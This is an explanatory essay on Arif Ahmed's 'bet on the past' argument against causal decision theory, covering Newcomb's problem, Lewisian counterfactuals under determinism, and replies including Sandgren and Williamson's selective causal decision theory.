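# Arif Ahmed's "Betting on the Past" argument against causal decision theory

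## Causal decision theory, counterfactuals and determinism

"Betting on the Past" is the philosopher Arif Ahmed's argument against causal decision theory (CDT), the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what your act cannot influence. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes an agent who believes the laws of nature are deterministic. He argues that CDT requires her to take a bet about the distant past that she is certain to lose, even though she could take one she is certain to win. In a companion case, CDT requires an agent to deny laws of nature that she is confident are true.

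### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists rank the acts open to an agent by expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent lists the ways the world might be, called states, and works out how good the act would be in each one. She then averages these values, weighting each by her credence in that state, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 written Cr.

An agent's weight for a state has to take account of the act she is evaluating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he does better not to study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The two main schools of decision theory disagree about how the weights should take account of the act.

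Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. It weights each state S by your conditional credence Cr(S | A), which is how confident you are in S given that you do act A. This works well for the student, since studying is good news about the exam. But one event can be evidence for another without influencing it, and CDT counts only influence. For example, if you toss a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads, you have some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss has no effect on the second.

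In 1969, Robert Nozick published the standard case that separates the two theories and named it Newcomb's problem, after the physicist William Newcomb. You face two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take it alone, and left it empty if she predicted you would take both. In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) suppose that her past predictions have been right 99% of the time.

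| | She foresaw one box | She foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that dollars measure value and that the predictor is 99% reliable whichever way people choose. EDT then gives these values:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one box, by a wide margin. For CDT the predictor's reliability drops out. She acted yesterday, and nothing you do now will move money in or out of the opaque box. Let q be your credence that the million is there. You must use the same q for both acts, because neither act affects it:

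One box: q × $1,000,000

Two boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of q. The table shows this without any arithmetic, since taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. This is an argument from causal dominance, which says that you should prefer one act to another if it does better in every state and your choice cannot influence which state obtains. The student's argument had the same form, but it failed because studying does influence whether he passes, whereas the choice in Newcomb's problem has no influence on the state.

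In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box tend to end up richer. Defenders of CDT accept this but reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, since anyone who finds $1,000,000 in the opaque box would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Howard Sobel held that this reply works even when the predictor is certain to be right. Others think that with a perfect predictor, the choice is simply between $1,000,000 and $1,000. CDT is also appealing in less exotic cases. If a medical condition causes both an illness and a taste for a harmless pleasure, then indulging the taste is a bad sign for your health but does not harm it, and most people would see no reason to abstain.

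### Two ways of stating the theory

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, start from a simple thought: a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. The answers are counterfactuals, statements of the form "if I were to do A, S would be the case", which philosophers write A □→ S. Robert Stalnaker had suggested in a letter to David Lewis in 1972 that credences in such statements could replace conditional credences in the formula for expected utility. Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal:

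U(A) = the sum, over all states S, of Cr(A □→ S) × V(A and S)

Here V(A and S) is the value of doing A in state S. In Newcomb's problem, "if I were to take one box, the million would be there" and "if I were to take both, the million would be there" are either both true or both false. The agent therefore gives them equal credence, and causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because that option dominates.

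The theory's formula is less closely tied to causation than its name suggests. Ahmed gives the example of an assassin who knows that an equally good backup will shoot if he does not. His shot would cause the victim's death, but the victim will die either way. Ahmed argues that only the second fact matters in deciding whether to shoot, and that the counterfactuals capture it.

Lewis's formulation, from 1981, puts the causal information into the states themselves. A dependency hypothesis, written K, is a full statement of how the things you care about depend causally on your present acts. In Newcomb's problem there are two. According to one, taking the opaque box alone would get you nothing and taking both would get you $1,000. According to the other, the amounts would be $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. You do not know which is true and your act has no bearing on which is true, so you weight each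 by your plain credence in it:

U(A) = the sum, over all dependency hypotheses K, of Cr(K) × the value of A's outcome according to K

The two formulas can disagree when outcomes depend on chance. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* describes a bet that costs $100 and pays back $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose that there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, each gets zero credence, and the first formula gives the bet a value of zero, the same as declining it. Lewis avoids this by letting dependency hypotheses specify the chances of outcomes. With a fair coin, the bet then has the correct value, −$99.50. The formulas agree, given modest assumptions about how to describe outcomes, when each act would have one definite outcome, as in Ahmed's bets. Ahmed counts at least five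 formulations of CDT and holds that they all imply the same choice in the bet on the past.

### What would have happened

Both formulas rely on counterfactuals, so the advice they yield depends on what makes a counterfactual true. Lewis answers this using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. For any A that could be true, "if A were the case, C would be" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. Which counterfactuals are true therefore depends on what makes one world closer than another.

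Ahmed uses the example of Richard Nixon and the button on a washing machine. If Nixon presses it, his clothes will be ready in an hour. Suppose he does not press it. What would have happened if he had?

On Lewis's account, the closest worlds where Nixon presses the button match the actual world in every detail until shortly before the press. Then something small goes differently. Perhaps a neuron fires in Nixon's brain that did not actually fire, and his finger comes down on the button. From there on events follow the actual laws of nature: the machine fills, turns and drains, and an hour later the clothes are ready. So it is true that if he had pressed the button, he would have had clean clothes. (Had he in fact pressed it, the closest such world would simply be the actual one, and nothing would have to go differently.)

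Lewis called the divergence a small miracle, meaning only that the firing neuron breaks the laws of the actual world. It need not break the laws of the world where it happens, which are slightly different, and no one in that world sees anything odd.

Counterfactuals that work this way are non-backtracking, meaning that you evaluate them with the past held fixed until shortly before the act. People sometimes reason the other way. Suppose the machine is empty and Nixon never starts an empty machine. Someone might say that if he had pressed the button, he would have loaded it first, and so would have had clean clothes. That reasoning runs from the act back to its likely causes, and it would be a poor guide to action, because pressing the button on an empty machine washes nothing. Likewise, on a backtracking reading of Newcomb's problem, if you were to take one box, the predictor would probably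 have foreseen it and the million would be there. Terence Horgan defended one-boxing along these lines in 1981. Ahmed, following Lewis, holds that a theory built on backtracking counterfactuals does not deserve the name "causal".

Lewis's detailed criteria for closeness are controversial. Adam Elga argued in 2000 that they do not even yield the shared past that Lewis wanted. But Ahmed needs only the shared past, which other philosophers accept without accepting Lewis's criteria. Jonathan Bennett, for example, regarded it as part of one acceptable way to make everyday counterfactual talk precise.

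### Determinism and the conflict

A different act may not require a miracle if some of the laws are probabilistic. The neuron might have had some chance of firing, and a world where it fires could share both our past and our laws. Determinism, the thesis that the laws and the complete state of the world at one time fix its state at all times, rules this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* defines the thesis in terms of what is entailed by a complete description of the world at a time together with a complete statement of the laws.

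Ahmed defines determinism carefully because his bets depend on the details. H is the true description of the world's state long ago, and L is the true statement of the laws. Saying that H and L determine an event means that the event occurs in every possible world where both are true. He prefers this to saying that one could deduce the event from H and L. A physicist's description of the remote past might mention electromagnetic and gravitational potentials but would hardly mention hands, so no sentence about raising a hand would follow from it by logic alone. Still, it might be true that the same hand goes up in every world with that past and those laws.

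He also borrows Lewis's account of laws, on which the laws of nature are the regularities that serve as axioms in the true system that best combines simplicity and strength. On this account, a law has to be true, so it cannot have exceptions. If something in a world breaches one of our laws, that law is false in that world.

None of this requires the agent to know what she will do. She can be certain that the past and the laws have settled whether she will raise her hand without knowing which way. Many philosophers think that she can also act freely. Soft determinism is the view that determinism is true and people still act freely. Ahmed relies on a single condition for freedom rather than a definition: an agent acts freely only if CDT should tell her what to do. He reasons that if you are free to do either of two things, there is some point in deliberating about which to do, and that a theory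 of rational choice should offer advice whenever there is a point in deliberating. Some defenders of CDT reject this step for the cases he has in mind, but it has obvious appeal, because someone who came to believe in determinism would still need advice about pensions or surgery.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* sets out a problem that determinism raises for causal decision theory. When you compare your options, you should hold fixed whatever you can't control, including the distant past and the laws of nature. But under determinism, the past and the laws together entail what you will do, which is supposed to be up to you. Suppose you are in fact going to lower your hand. To evaluate raising it, you have to consider worlds where you raise it, and in every one of them either the past or the laws are different.

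Stating CDT without counterfactuals does not help much. Brian Skyrms stated it in terms of the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence, and the past and the laws of nature both seem to qualify. But if the agent includes both in full, each of her hypotheses about those factors is consistent with only one of her acts, and the formula requires values for combinations of acts and hypotheses that could not occur.

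The conflict is harmless in everyday decisions. Lewis holds the past fixed and allows a "miracle", a violation of the actual laws. Nixon cares about his shirts, not about whether one neuron obeyed those laws, so the miracle makes no difference to the value of pressing the button. In Ahmed's cases, however, the agent's winnings depend on the past and the laws themselves, and no possible world has the same past, the same laws and a different act.

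## The bet on the past

Ahmed first set out his bet on the past in a 2010 draft, *Causal Decision Theory is false*. He published it in 2014 as *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*. The bet also opens chapter 5 of his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, published the same year. In the book, an agent called Alice must either raise or lower her hand, and each movement commits her to a bet on a proposition P.

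| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| A1: raise your hand | $10 | −$1 |
| A2: lower your hand | $1 | −$10 |

Alice bets that P is true whether she raises or lowers her hand. If she raises it, she stakes $1 to win $10, and if she lowers it, she stakes $10 to win $1. The choice is unusual because P is roughly the proposition that the past has caused her to lower her hand now. She believes in determinism but does not know which way her hand will go.

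### The wording of P

Ahmed needs a proposition that Alice's choice cannot influence. The rough version of P does not meet this requirement. The past cannot have caused Alice to lower her hand unless she lowers it, so she could make the rough version false by raising her hand.

His precise version specifies a date, which is Christmas Day, 10 million BC, in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. P is true if the state of the world on that date, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that Alice now lowers her hand. "The actual world" is a rigid designator here, an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible world. To evaluate P in another possible world, we look at that world's state in 10 million BC but keep using our own laws.

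Ahmed illustrates this with an electron. Suppose that, given the actual laws, Alice lowers her hand now if a certain electron was in a certain state on that Christmas Day. Then P is true in every possible world where the electron was in that state, including worlds with different laws where she raises her hand and worlds where she does not exist. Whether P is true in a world depends only on what that world was like in 10 million BC.

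The argument would fail if P referred instead to the laws of whichever world we were considering. Suppose Alice will in fact lower her hand. The closest world where she raises it has the same past as ours until a small miracle just before the act. The past and laws of that world cannot determine that she lowers her hand, because she raises it there. The reworded proposition would therefore be actually true but false if she raised her hand, so it would depend on her choice. With the rigid wording, P stays true in that world, because the electron was in the same state.

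Ahmed sees nothing wrong with betting on a rigidly worded proposition. You could bet that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocal lenses, even though the name "Benjamin Franklin" is also rigid.

### The three premises

Ahmed's argument runs as follows:

- Relevance premise: if CDT is true, it gives Alice correct advice.
- Descriptive premise: CDT advises her to raise her hand.
- Normative premise: the correct advice is to lower it.

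If all three premises are true, CDT is false. The relevance premise follows from soft determinism as Ahmed understands it, but philosophers who deny that Alice faces a real decision reject this premise. The other two need more argument.

To establish the descriptive premise, let p be Alice's credence in P. The closest worlds where she raises her hand and the closest worlds where she lowers it all share the actual past until shortly before now. P is therefore true in all of them or false in all of them, and Alice must use the same p for both acts. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works out the values:

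Raise: p × 10 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 11p − 1

Lower: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

Raising her hand is better by $9 for any value of p. This is another case of causal dominance, since raising it pays $9 more in each column of the table.

The value of p depends on what Alice expects to do. If she is nearly sure that she will lower her hand, p is close to 1, so CDT values raising it at about $10 and lowering it at about $1. If she then follows CDT and decides to raise it, p falls towards 0 and the values fall to about −$1 and −$10. She now expects to lose about a dollar, but CDT still recommends raising her hand because, by its calculation, lowering it would lose her about $10.

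EDT uses conditional credences instead. If Alice is certain of determinism, she is certain that P is true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it:

Raise: 0 × 10 + 1 × (−1) = −1

Lower: 1 × 1 + 0 × (−10) = +1

A defender of CDT could try to reject the descriptive premise by adopting a different theory of causation. On the agency theory, which Menzies and Price defended in 1993, causes are essentially means of control. B depends causally on A if the correlation between them would persist when a free agent manipulated A directly. Alice moves her hand freely and its position still matches P, so on this theory her act influences the distant past. CDT then agrees with EDT that she should lower her hand.

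Ahmed could accept a theory of causation that implied some backward causation in quantum experiments. But if determinism is true, the agency theory implies that every human action causes each of the past events that determined it, and he doubts that such a theory is about causation at all. He thinks our ordinary concept also reflects our needs to predict and explain events, as well as to control them. He leaves the option open to anyone who can believe the consequence. They can keep CDT, provided they accept that everything we do influences the distant past. (Cian Dorr's account of counterfactuals also favours lowering the hand, without backward causation, because it implies that the past would have been slightly different if Alice had acted differently.)

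### The case for lowering the hand

Ahmed finds the normative premise hard to argue for because it seems so obvious to him. Alice can work out in advance that anyone in her position who lowers her hand will gain $1, and anyone who raises it will lose $1. A bookmaker could offer her the same choice as often as he liked, and could be certain of taking a dollar from her every time she raised her hand.

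Kment agrees that she should lower it. He compares raising her hand to betting that you are not taking that very bet. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* illustrates the same intuition with a simpler bet. You win $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept the bet, and lose $1 if they do not. McNamara says that if you are certain of determinism, accepting is like taking free money.

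Ahmed also redescribes the choice as a bet about the laws. Suppose that P is false, so that Alice is in fact going to raise her hand. The closest world where she raises it is then the actual world, where nothing breaks the laws, and she loses $1. If P is true, she is in fact going to lower her hand. The closest world where she raises it then contains a small miracle, and in that world she wins $10. The same reasoning applies to lowering her hand, and it gives a new table:

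| | The actual laws hold | Something breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| A1: raise your hand | −$1 | $10 |
| A2: lower your hand | $1 | −$10 |

Raising her hand now looks like a bet at 10 to 1 that something will break the laws of nature in the next few minutes, which Alice is certain will not happen.

A defender of CDT can reply that CDT weights the columns of this table by Alice's credence that the laws would hold if she performed the act in question, not by her credence that they will hold. If she is going to lower her hand, the laws will hold, but they would not have held if she had raised it. The weight on the first column is therefore 1 − p for raising her hand and p for lowering it, and with those weights the table gives 11p − 1 and 11p − 10, as before. Someone who was content with the first calculation has no new reason to worry about the second. Ahmed says that he is presenting the intuition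 in a compelling way, not arguing for it. Still, it is uncomfortable for CDT that Alice should give any weight to a breach of the laws when she is certain that there will not be one.

Ahmed uses an example from tennis to explain where he thinks the theory goes wrong. An oracle tells you that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, and that Nadal will win all of those on clay. Their next match is on clay. You should bet on Nadal, because the record on clay is more relevant than the overall record. In Ahmed's view, CDT relies on the equivalent of the overall record. It compares how Alice would do by raising or lowering her hand across a range of nearby possible worlds, and raising does better overall. But Alice will collect her winnings in the actual world, where lowering does better.

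### Settling the bet

Nobody has a record of the world in 10 million BC, so the obvious way to decide whether Alice has won is to watch her hand. If she lowers it, P must be true. Schwarz (2021), in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, objects that her winnings then depend on her hand and not on the past. She gets $1 for lowering it and loses $1 for raising it, and she has complete control over which she does. CDT also recommends lowering it, so the case is not a counterexample to CDT.

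The published article has a section on the payment mechanism, and Schwarz reports Ahmed's answer, which is to remove the bookmaker and suppose that Alice simply cares about the past. She strongly wants P to be true, and she also likes raising her hand. This version can reproduce the original payoffs exactly. Suppose that the truth of P is worth 11 to her and that raising her hand is worth 9:

| | P is true | P is false |
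|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | 20 | 9 |
| Lower your hand | 11 | 0 |

Subtracting 10 from every entry gives the original table, so CDT still recommends that Alice raise her hand. But the case for lowering it can no longer rely on the bookmaker and the lost dollar. If she lowers her hand, she gives up a pleasure she was certain to get by raising it, and in return she learns that the distant past was as she wanted it to be.

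Schwarz's other objection concerns the word "actual". He imagines a bet on the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. Betting on it pays $1 if it is true and costs $10 if it is false. Betting against it pays $10 if it is false and costs $1 if it is true. The proposition seems trivially true, so you should surely bet on it. But suppose you are going to do so. If you had bet against it instead, your bet, at least, would have been different from how it actually is, so the proposition would have been false and you would have won $10. CDT therefore appears to recommend betting against a logical truth.

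Schwarz argues that the sentence expresses two propositions. One is trivial, because whichever world turns out to be actual, everything in it is as it actually is. The other is true in only one possible world, ours, and betting on it would be reckless unless you knew exactly which world you were in. The bet looks safe because we read the sentence in the trivial sense, but we switch to the other sense when we ask what would have happened.

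P can mislead in the same way. On its most natural reading, "the past and the actual laws determine that Alice lowers her hand" means little more than that she will lower it and that this will not happen by chance. She can make that false by raising her hand, so on this reading CDT recommends lowering it.

Ahmed says that he intends the rigid reading, and he uses it throughout his derivation, so the descriptive premise still stands. The normative premise is easier to challenge, because readers who think it obvious that Alice should lower her hand may have the natural reading in mind, and on that reading CDT also recommends lowering it.

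In the book, Ahmed avoids the word by defining P using a particular system of laws that Alice is confident is true. P is now the proposition that this system, together with the ancient state of the world, entails that she lowers her hand. This weakens his case slightly, because she might be wrong about the laws and so her loss is no longer quite certain. Suppose she is 99% confident in the system whichever act she performs. EDT then values lowering her hand at no less than 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89, and raising it at no more than −0.89. The gap is still wide, and CDT still values raising her hand 9 more than lowering it.

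### Newcomb's problem again

With both problems fixed, Schwarz disagrees with Ahmed. He has only a weak intuition about the case, and it favours raising the hand. P is in effect a prediction that Alice will lower it. It would be good news if the past contained that prediction, but she has no control over whether it does. She controls only whether to do something she enjoys. Schwarz puts little weight on this, and leans towards the view that there is no fact about what she should do.

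Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, makes the parallel with Newcomb's problem exact. In his variant, an agent cares a great deal about whether the world in 1900 was in a certain kind of state, and slightly prefers the hand movement that is evidence that it was not. These preferences have the same structure as wanting both the million and the extra thousand. The agent is certain that she cannot influence the past, and the movement she slightly prefers is better whatever the past was like. Since the same facts support taking both boxes, Elga concludes that people sympathetic to CDT are under pressure to accept the dominant act here too.

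Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, gives the corresponding defence of raising the hand in the original bet. Raising it is evidence that P is false and that Alice will lose $1, but if P is false, she would have lost $10 by lowering her hand. Weirich points out that Ahmed does not accept causal dominance, since he allows dominance reasoning only when the acts are not evidence about the states. An appeal to dominance therefore cannot settle the dispute.

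Alice is certain that P will match her act, so her case most closely resembles a version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. One could therefore object that Ahmed has found nothing new, since everyone already knew that CDT recommends the less profitable choice in that version. *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives two replies.

Opinion about Newcomb's problem is divided, even when the predictor is perfect. But everyone to whom Ahmed had described his own case, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred to lower the hand, including defenders of CDT, who insisted that their theory did not really recommend raising it.

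Schwarz's objections weaken this reply. Ahmed was describing a bet for money, and his listeners may well have imagined someone watching the hand and paying out accordingly. If so, the defenders of CDT were right about the case they had in mind. The agreement has not lasted, either. McNamara reports that some philosophers now accept raising the hand because the case is so like Newcomb's problem, although he thinks the two differ in important ways.

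The other reply is that Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is easy to dismiss as fantasy. Only a "space cadet", in Richard Jeffrey's phrase, would believe that a supernatural being had foreseen his choice and rewarded him for it, and it may not matter much if CDT gives such a person bad advice. Ahmed contrasts this belief with soft determinism, which he says some of his best friends accept.

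That is a fair point about Alice's beliefs, but without the bookmaker, the case also requires her to care about the state of the universe in 10 million BC, and only because of what it implies about her hand. Hardly anyone has preferences like that. A bookmaker with a complete record of the ancient world could make it a bet for money again, since he could settle it without looking at her hand. But anyone who had that record and could work out its implications would be a perfect predictor, which would make the case as far-fetched as Newcomb's problem.

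Alice's bet still differs from the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor is right 99% of the time. About one in a hundred people who take both boxes in that version finds the million and leaves with $1,001,000, whereas nobody who raises her hand wins the $10 if determinism is true. Kment describes an argument for taking both boxes: if you knew what was in the opaque box, you would take both whatever it was, so you should do the same without knowing. Alice cannot reason in quite this way, because if she is certain of determinism and learns that P is true, she also learns that she is about to lower her hand.

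## Whether the bet is a real decision, and which outcomes count

A defender of CDT can reject Ahmed's relevance premise by denying that Alice has a decision to make. If the past has already settled how she will move her hand, CDT does not apply to her situation, so it has not recommended a bad choice.

### Finding out and choosing

Howard Sobel took this line in *Infallible predictors* (1988). He was discussing Newcomb's problem with a predictor who cannot err, but his reasoning also applies to Alice. Sandgren and Williamson quote his argument that a consistent agent in that position must think that only one act is open to her, even if she does not know which. If she thought she was free to do either, she would be treating a false prediction as possible while believing it impossible.

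Sobel's reasoning has an unacceptable consequence for anyone who thinks people can act freely in a deterministic world. Determinism applies to every act, not only to bets, so his reasoning implies that a convinced determinist could not consistently deliberate about whether to carry an umbrella.

James Joyce gave a more careful version in a 2016 review of Ahmed's book. In the passage that Sandgren and Williamson quote, he considers an agent who frames her decision so that each state entails a single act. He says such an agent "is engaging in an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". She is finding out what she will do. Whatever Alice does, she could not have done otherwise, so she could not have done better.

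On this account, whether to take an umbrella is still a real choice. "Rain" and "no rain" are enough to work out how each act would turn out, and both acts are compatible with each of them. You would have no choice relative to states such as "it rains and the laws determine that you take an umbrella", but you don't need to divide the possibilities that way. Alice can't avoid states that fix her act, because her winnings depend on whether P is true, and that settles what she does.

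Joyce had a reason to keep his objection narrow. His *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007) rejects Richard Jeffrey's argument that people in Newcomb's problem cannot see themselves as choosing freely. According to Gallow's review of *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Joyce even made it part of the definition of Newcomb's problem, in a later essay, that you are certain your act will match an earlier state of your brain. So he does not think this kind of certainty stops you from choosing. His objection to Alice's bet must instead be that the states she is betting on themselves fix her act.

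According to Kment, Joyce considers an agent who is highly confident of determinism but not certain. Joyce argues that she has a choice only if determinism is false, so she should evaluate her acts on the assumption that it is false. On that assumption, raising her hand still pays $9 more whether or not the proposition she is betting on is true, and Joyce concludes that she should raise it. So for anyone with the slightest doubt about determinism, Joyce's reply leads back to the advice that Ahmed finds absurd.

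Kment doubts that determinism would take the decision away, since the past might determine an act by determining that the agent genuinely decides on it. He also offers a bet on determinism itself:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet on indeterminism | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

Suppose you are 99% confident of determinism whichever way you bet. If you ignore the first column because you would have no real choice there, you will bet on indeterminism for the sake of a dollar, which seems plainly wrong.

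### A bet without determinism

Ahmed answers that decision theory should guide the "decisions" people actually face, whether or not they are free in a sense that determinism would rule out. If CDT did not apply to agents in a deterministic world, any evidence for determinism would also be evidence that it does not apply to us. Joyce can accept this point for ordinary decisions, such as those about umbrellas and pensions, while denying that it extends to Alice's bet.

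In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed also argues that the conflict survives without determinism. He imagines laws that give only probabilities, and a proposition Q about the distant past. Anyone who takes the evidence seriously should be 20% confident of Q given that she does A1 and 80% confident given that she does A2.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | $3 | −$1 |
| A2 | $1 | −$3 |

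A1 pays $2 more in each column, and the agent has no influence over Q, so CDT recommends A1. The conditional credences favour A2:

A1: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.20

A2: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = +0.20

CDT and EDT also disagree for other credences and payoffs. Let n be the credence in Q given A1 and 1 − n the credence in Q given A2, with n below one half, and suppose the prize and the loss are each $x instead of $3. CDT prefers A1 whenever x is more than 1, and EDT prefers A2 whenever x is less than (1 − n)/n. If n is 20%, the two theories disagree for every x between 1 and 4.

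Neither Sobel nor Joyce can deny that this is a real decision, since no state fixes the act. But the variant lacks the feature that made Alice's bet so awkward for CDT, because one in five people who choose A1 will win $3. It has the structure of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 80% of the time, so someone who already takes both boxes there has no new reason to be embarrassed about choosing A1.

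### Partial Determination

Sandgren and Williamson agree with Ahmed that Alice should lower her hand, and with Joyce that it matters how she describes the states. But they reject Joyce's conclusion that she has nothing to decide. Alice does not know what the past has determined, so she can deliberate about both acts just as she would about whether to take an umbrella. They see no reason why caring about what the past has determined should mean she has no decision to make.

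Sandgren and Williamson also describe a case where "no decision" is unhelpful advice. There are two acts, A1 and A2, and three possible pasts. Pasts 1 and 2 determine A1, and past 3 determines A2. A1 loses $100 in past 1, wins $200 in past 2, and pays nothing in past 3. A2 pays $100 in past 3 and nothing in the other two. Barbara is practically certain that she is in past 1, and Ian that he is in past 2. Sandgren and Williamson say that Barbara should take A2 and Ian should take A1. If we told both that decision theory gives them no advice, they could fairly complain that we had ignored their disagreement about the past.

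Joyce could insist that neither of them has a choice, but he cannot say this about the case that Sandgren and Williamson call Partial Determination, where each state rules out one act and leaves two open. The brackets mark outcomes that could occur only if the laws of nature were violated.

| | P: rules out A1 | Q: rules out A2 | R: rules out A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | ($100) | $0 | $0 |
| A2 | $10 | ($0) | $10 |
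| A3 | $10 | $10 | ($0) |

Under CDT, A1 is worth $100 × Cr(P), and neither of the other acts is worth more than $10. CDT therefore recommends A1 to anyone whose credence in P is above 10%. Yet nobody who takes A1 can win anything, because A1 is possible only if P is false. Anyone who takes A2 or A3 is certain to get $10.

Joyce's version of CDT, in which the agent revises her credences as she deliberates, does not solve the problem. If she starts with equal credence in the three states, and each act would leave her equally confident of the two states compatible with it, her deliberation settles at a 17/19 chance of taking A1.

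Joyce might reply that the agent does have a choice, but that her options depend on the state. If P is true, for instance, she was choosing between A2 and A3 all along. She cannot use this fact while deliberating, because she does not know whether P is true.

### Selective causal decision theory

Sandgren and Williamson's alternative starts with an agent, Simone, who is convinced that the laws are deterministic. She can bet on H, a proposition about the past that she is 99% confident is true. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows that H and the laws together determine that she does not bet.

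CDT values the bet at 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90. It may well be true that if Simone bet, she would win the car. Sandgren and Williamson say this counterfactual is irrelevant to her decision. She knows she could win only if the laws were different, so betting in the hope of winning would be wishful thinking.

They build this idea into selective causal decision theory (SDT), a revision of CDT that ignores outcomes known to require a breach of the laws. It has three steps:

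1. For each act, the agent strikes out every dependency hypothesis under which she takes the act to require a breach of the laws.
2. She spreads her credence over the hypotheses that remain for that act. If D is the proposition that one of the struck-out hypotheses is true, her new credence in a hypothesis K is Cr(K | not-D).
3. She calculates expected utility in the usual causal way with these new credences, and chooses an act with the highest value. An act with no hypotheses left is not permissible.

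In Alice's bet, P and its negation serve as the dependency hypotheses. Given P, raising her hand would breach the laws, so she strikes out P when she evaluates raising it. Given not-P, lowering it would breach them. With Ahmed's payoffs, one outcome remains for each act:

Raise: Cr(not-P | not-P) × (−1) = −1

Lower: Cr(P | P) × 1 = +1

So SDT recommends lowering her hand. (Sandgren and Williamson's version pays $2 for lowering it when P is true, which changes the second value to 2.) SDT also recommends that Simone refuse her bet, and in Partial Determination it values A1 at $0 and the other two acts at $10 each. Ordinary CDT cannot ignore one entry in a table and keep the rest of the column, as SDT does. It can only ignore the whole column, by giving that state a credence of zero.

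Believing in determinism is not enough to exclude any outcome from the calculation. A determinist choosing whether to carry an umbrella knows that one of her acts would breach the laws, but she does not know which, so she weighs every outcome and SDT gives the same result as CDT.

When people are unsure about determinism, SDT's recommendation also depends on how likely they think it is. Suppose we add a third column to Alice's table for a state in which the past leaves both acts open. In that state, raising her hand wins $10 and lowering it loses $10. CDT recommends raising her hand whatever her credences are. If Alice thinks the two deterministic states are equally likely, SDT recommends lowering it as long as her credence in the third state is below 1 in 21.

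### Is SDT still causal?

Ahmed considered a simpler form of this proposal, which objects that his table is misleading because a determinist knows that two of its four outcomes cannot occur. On this view, the table should have one column, with −$1 for raising the hand and $1 for lowering it, and CDT would recommend lowering it.

Ahmed replies that a causal theory has to count all four outcomes. Before Alice decides, she has some nonzero credence in P. CDT uses that credence for both acts, so it is also the weight on the $10 prize for raising her hand. He thinks that anyone who insists on the single column has given up the causal theory.

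Sandgren and Williamson accept this as a description of ordinary CDT but deny that every causal theory must work that way. In their view, a theory is causal because it measures expected utility by what acts would bring about. The agent may first use her beliefs about the actual world to decide which outcomes to include in the calculation.

This dispute is partly about which theories count as "causal", but SDT does give up something substantive by recommending a causally dominated act to Alice. Dominance is the usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so a supporter of SDT who makes that argument must explain why dominance counts in Newcomb's problem but not in Alice's case.

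Sandgren and Williamson deny that SDT is a form of evidentialism, although it gives Alice's acts the same values as EDT, −1 and +1. They argue that Alice excludes the $10 prize because of what she believes about the laws, not because raising her hand would be evidence against P. The two theories therefore disagree about Newcomb's problem when you are certain that the predictor has foreseen your choice but do not think that the laws rule out a mistake. EDT recommends taking one box, and SDT recommends taking both.

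They leave open whether an agent should also set aside outcomes that a time-traveller or an oracle has told her will not happen. If she should, a sufficiently trustworthy predictor would give her a reason to take one box. SDT becomes harder to tell apart from EDT as it allows more grounds for setting outcomes aside.

### When certainty falls to 99%

So far Alice has been certain which outcomes would breach the laws. Suppose instead she is 99% confident that P determines that she lowers her hand, and 99% confident that not-P determines that she raises it. Sandgren and Williamson describe three rules she might use but do not choose between them.

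Under the strict rule, she excludes an outcome only if she is certain it would break the laws. She is no longer certain, so all four outcomes count and SDT recommends raising her hand. A doubt of one in a million would have the same effect. In 1984, Teddy Seidenfeld objected to theories that treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one, and his objection seems to apply here. Sandgren and Williamson reply that a tiny drop in credence can mark the difference between an impossible outcome and an unlikely one, and that causal decision theorists already take unlikely outcomes seriously, such as finding the million after taking both boxes.

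That is a reasonable defence of the sudden change, but it means that SDT's advice would rarely differ from CDT's. Hardly anyone is certain of determinism, let alone of a particular set of deterministic laws. In the version of the bet in Ahmed's book, where Alice might be wrong about the laws, she should raise her hand according to both CDT and SDT with the strict rule.

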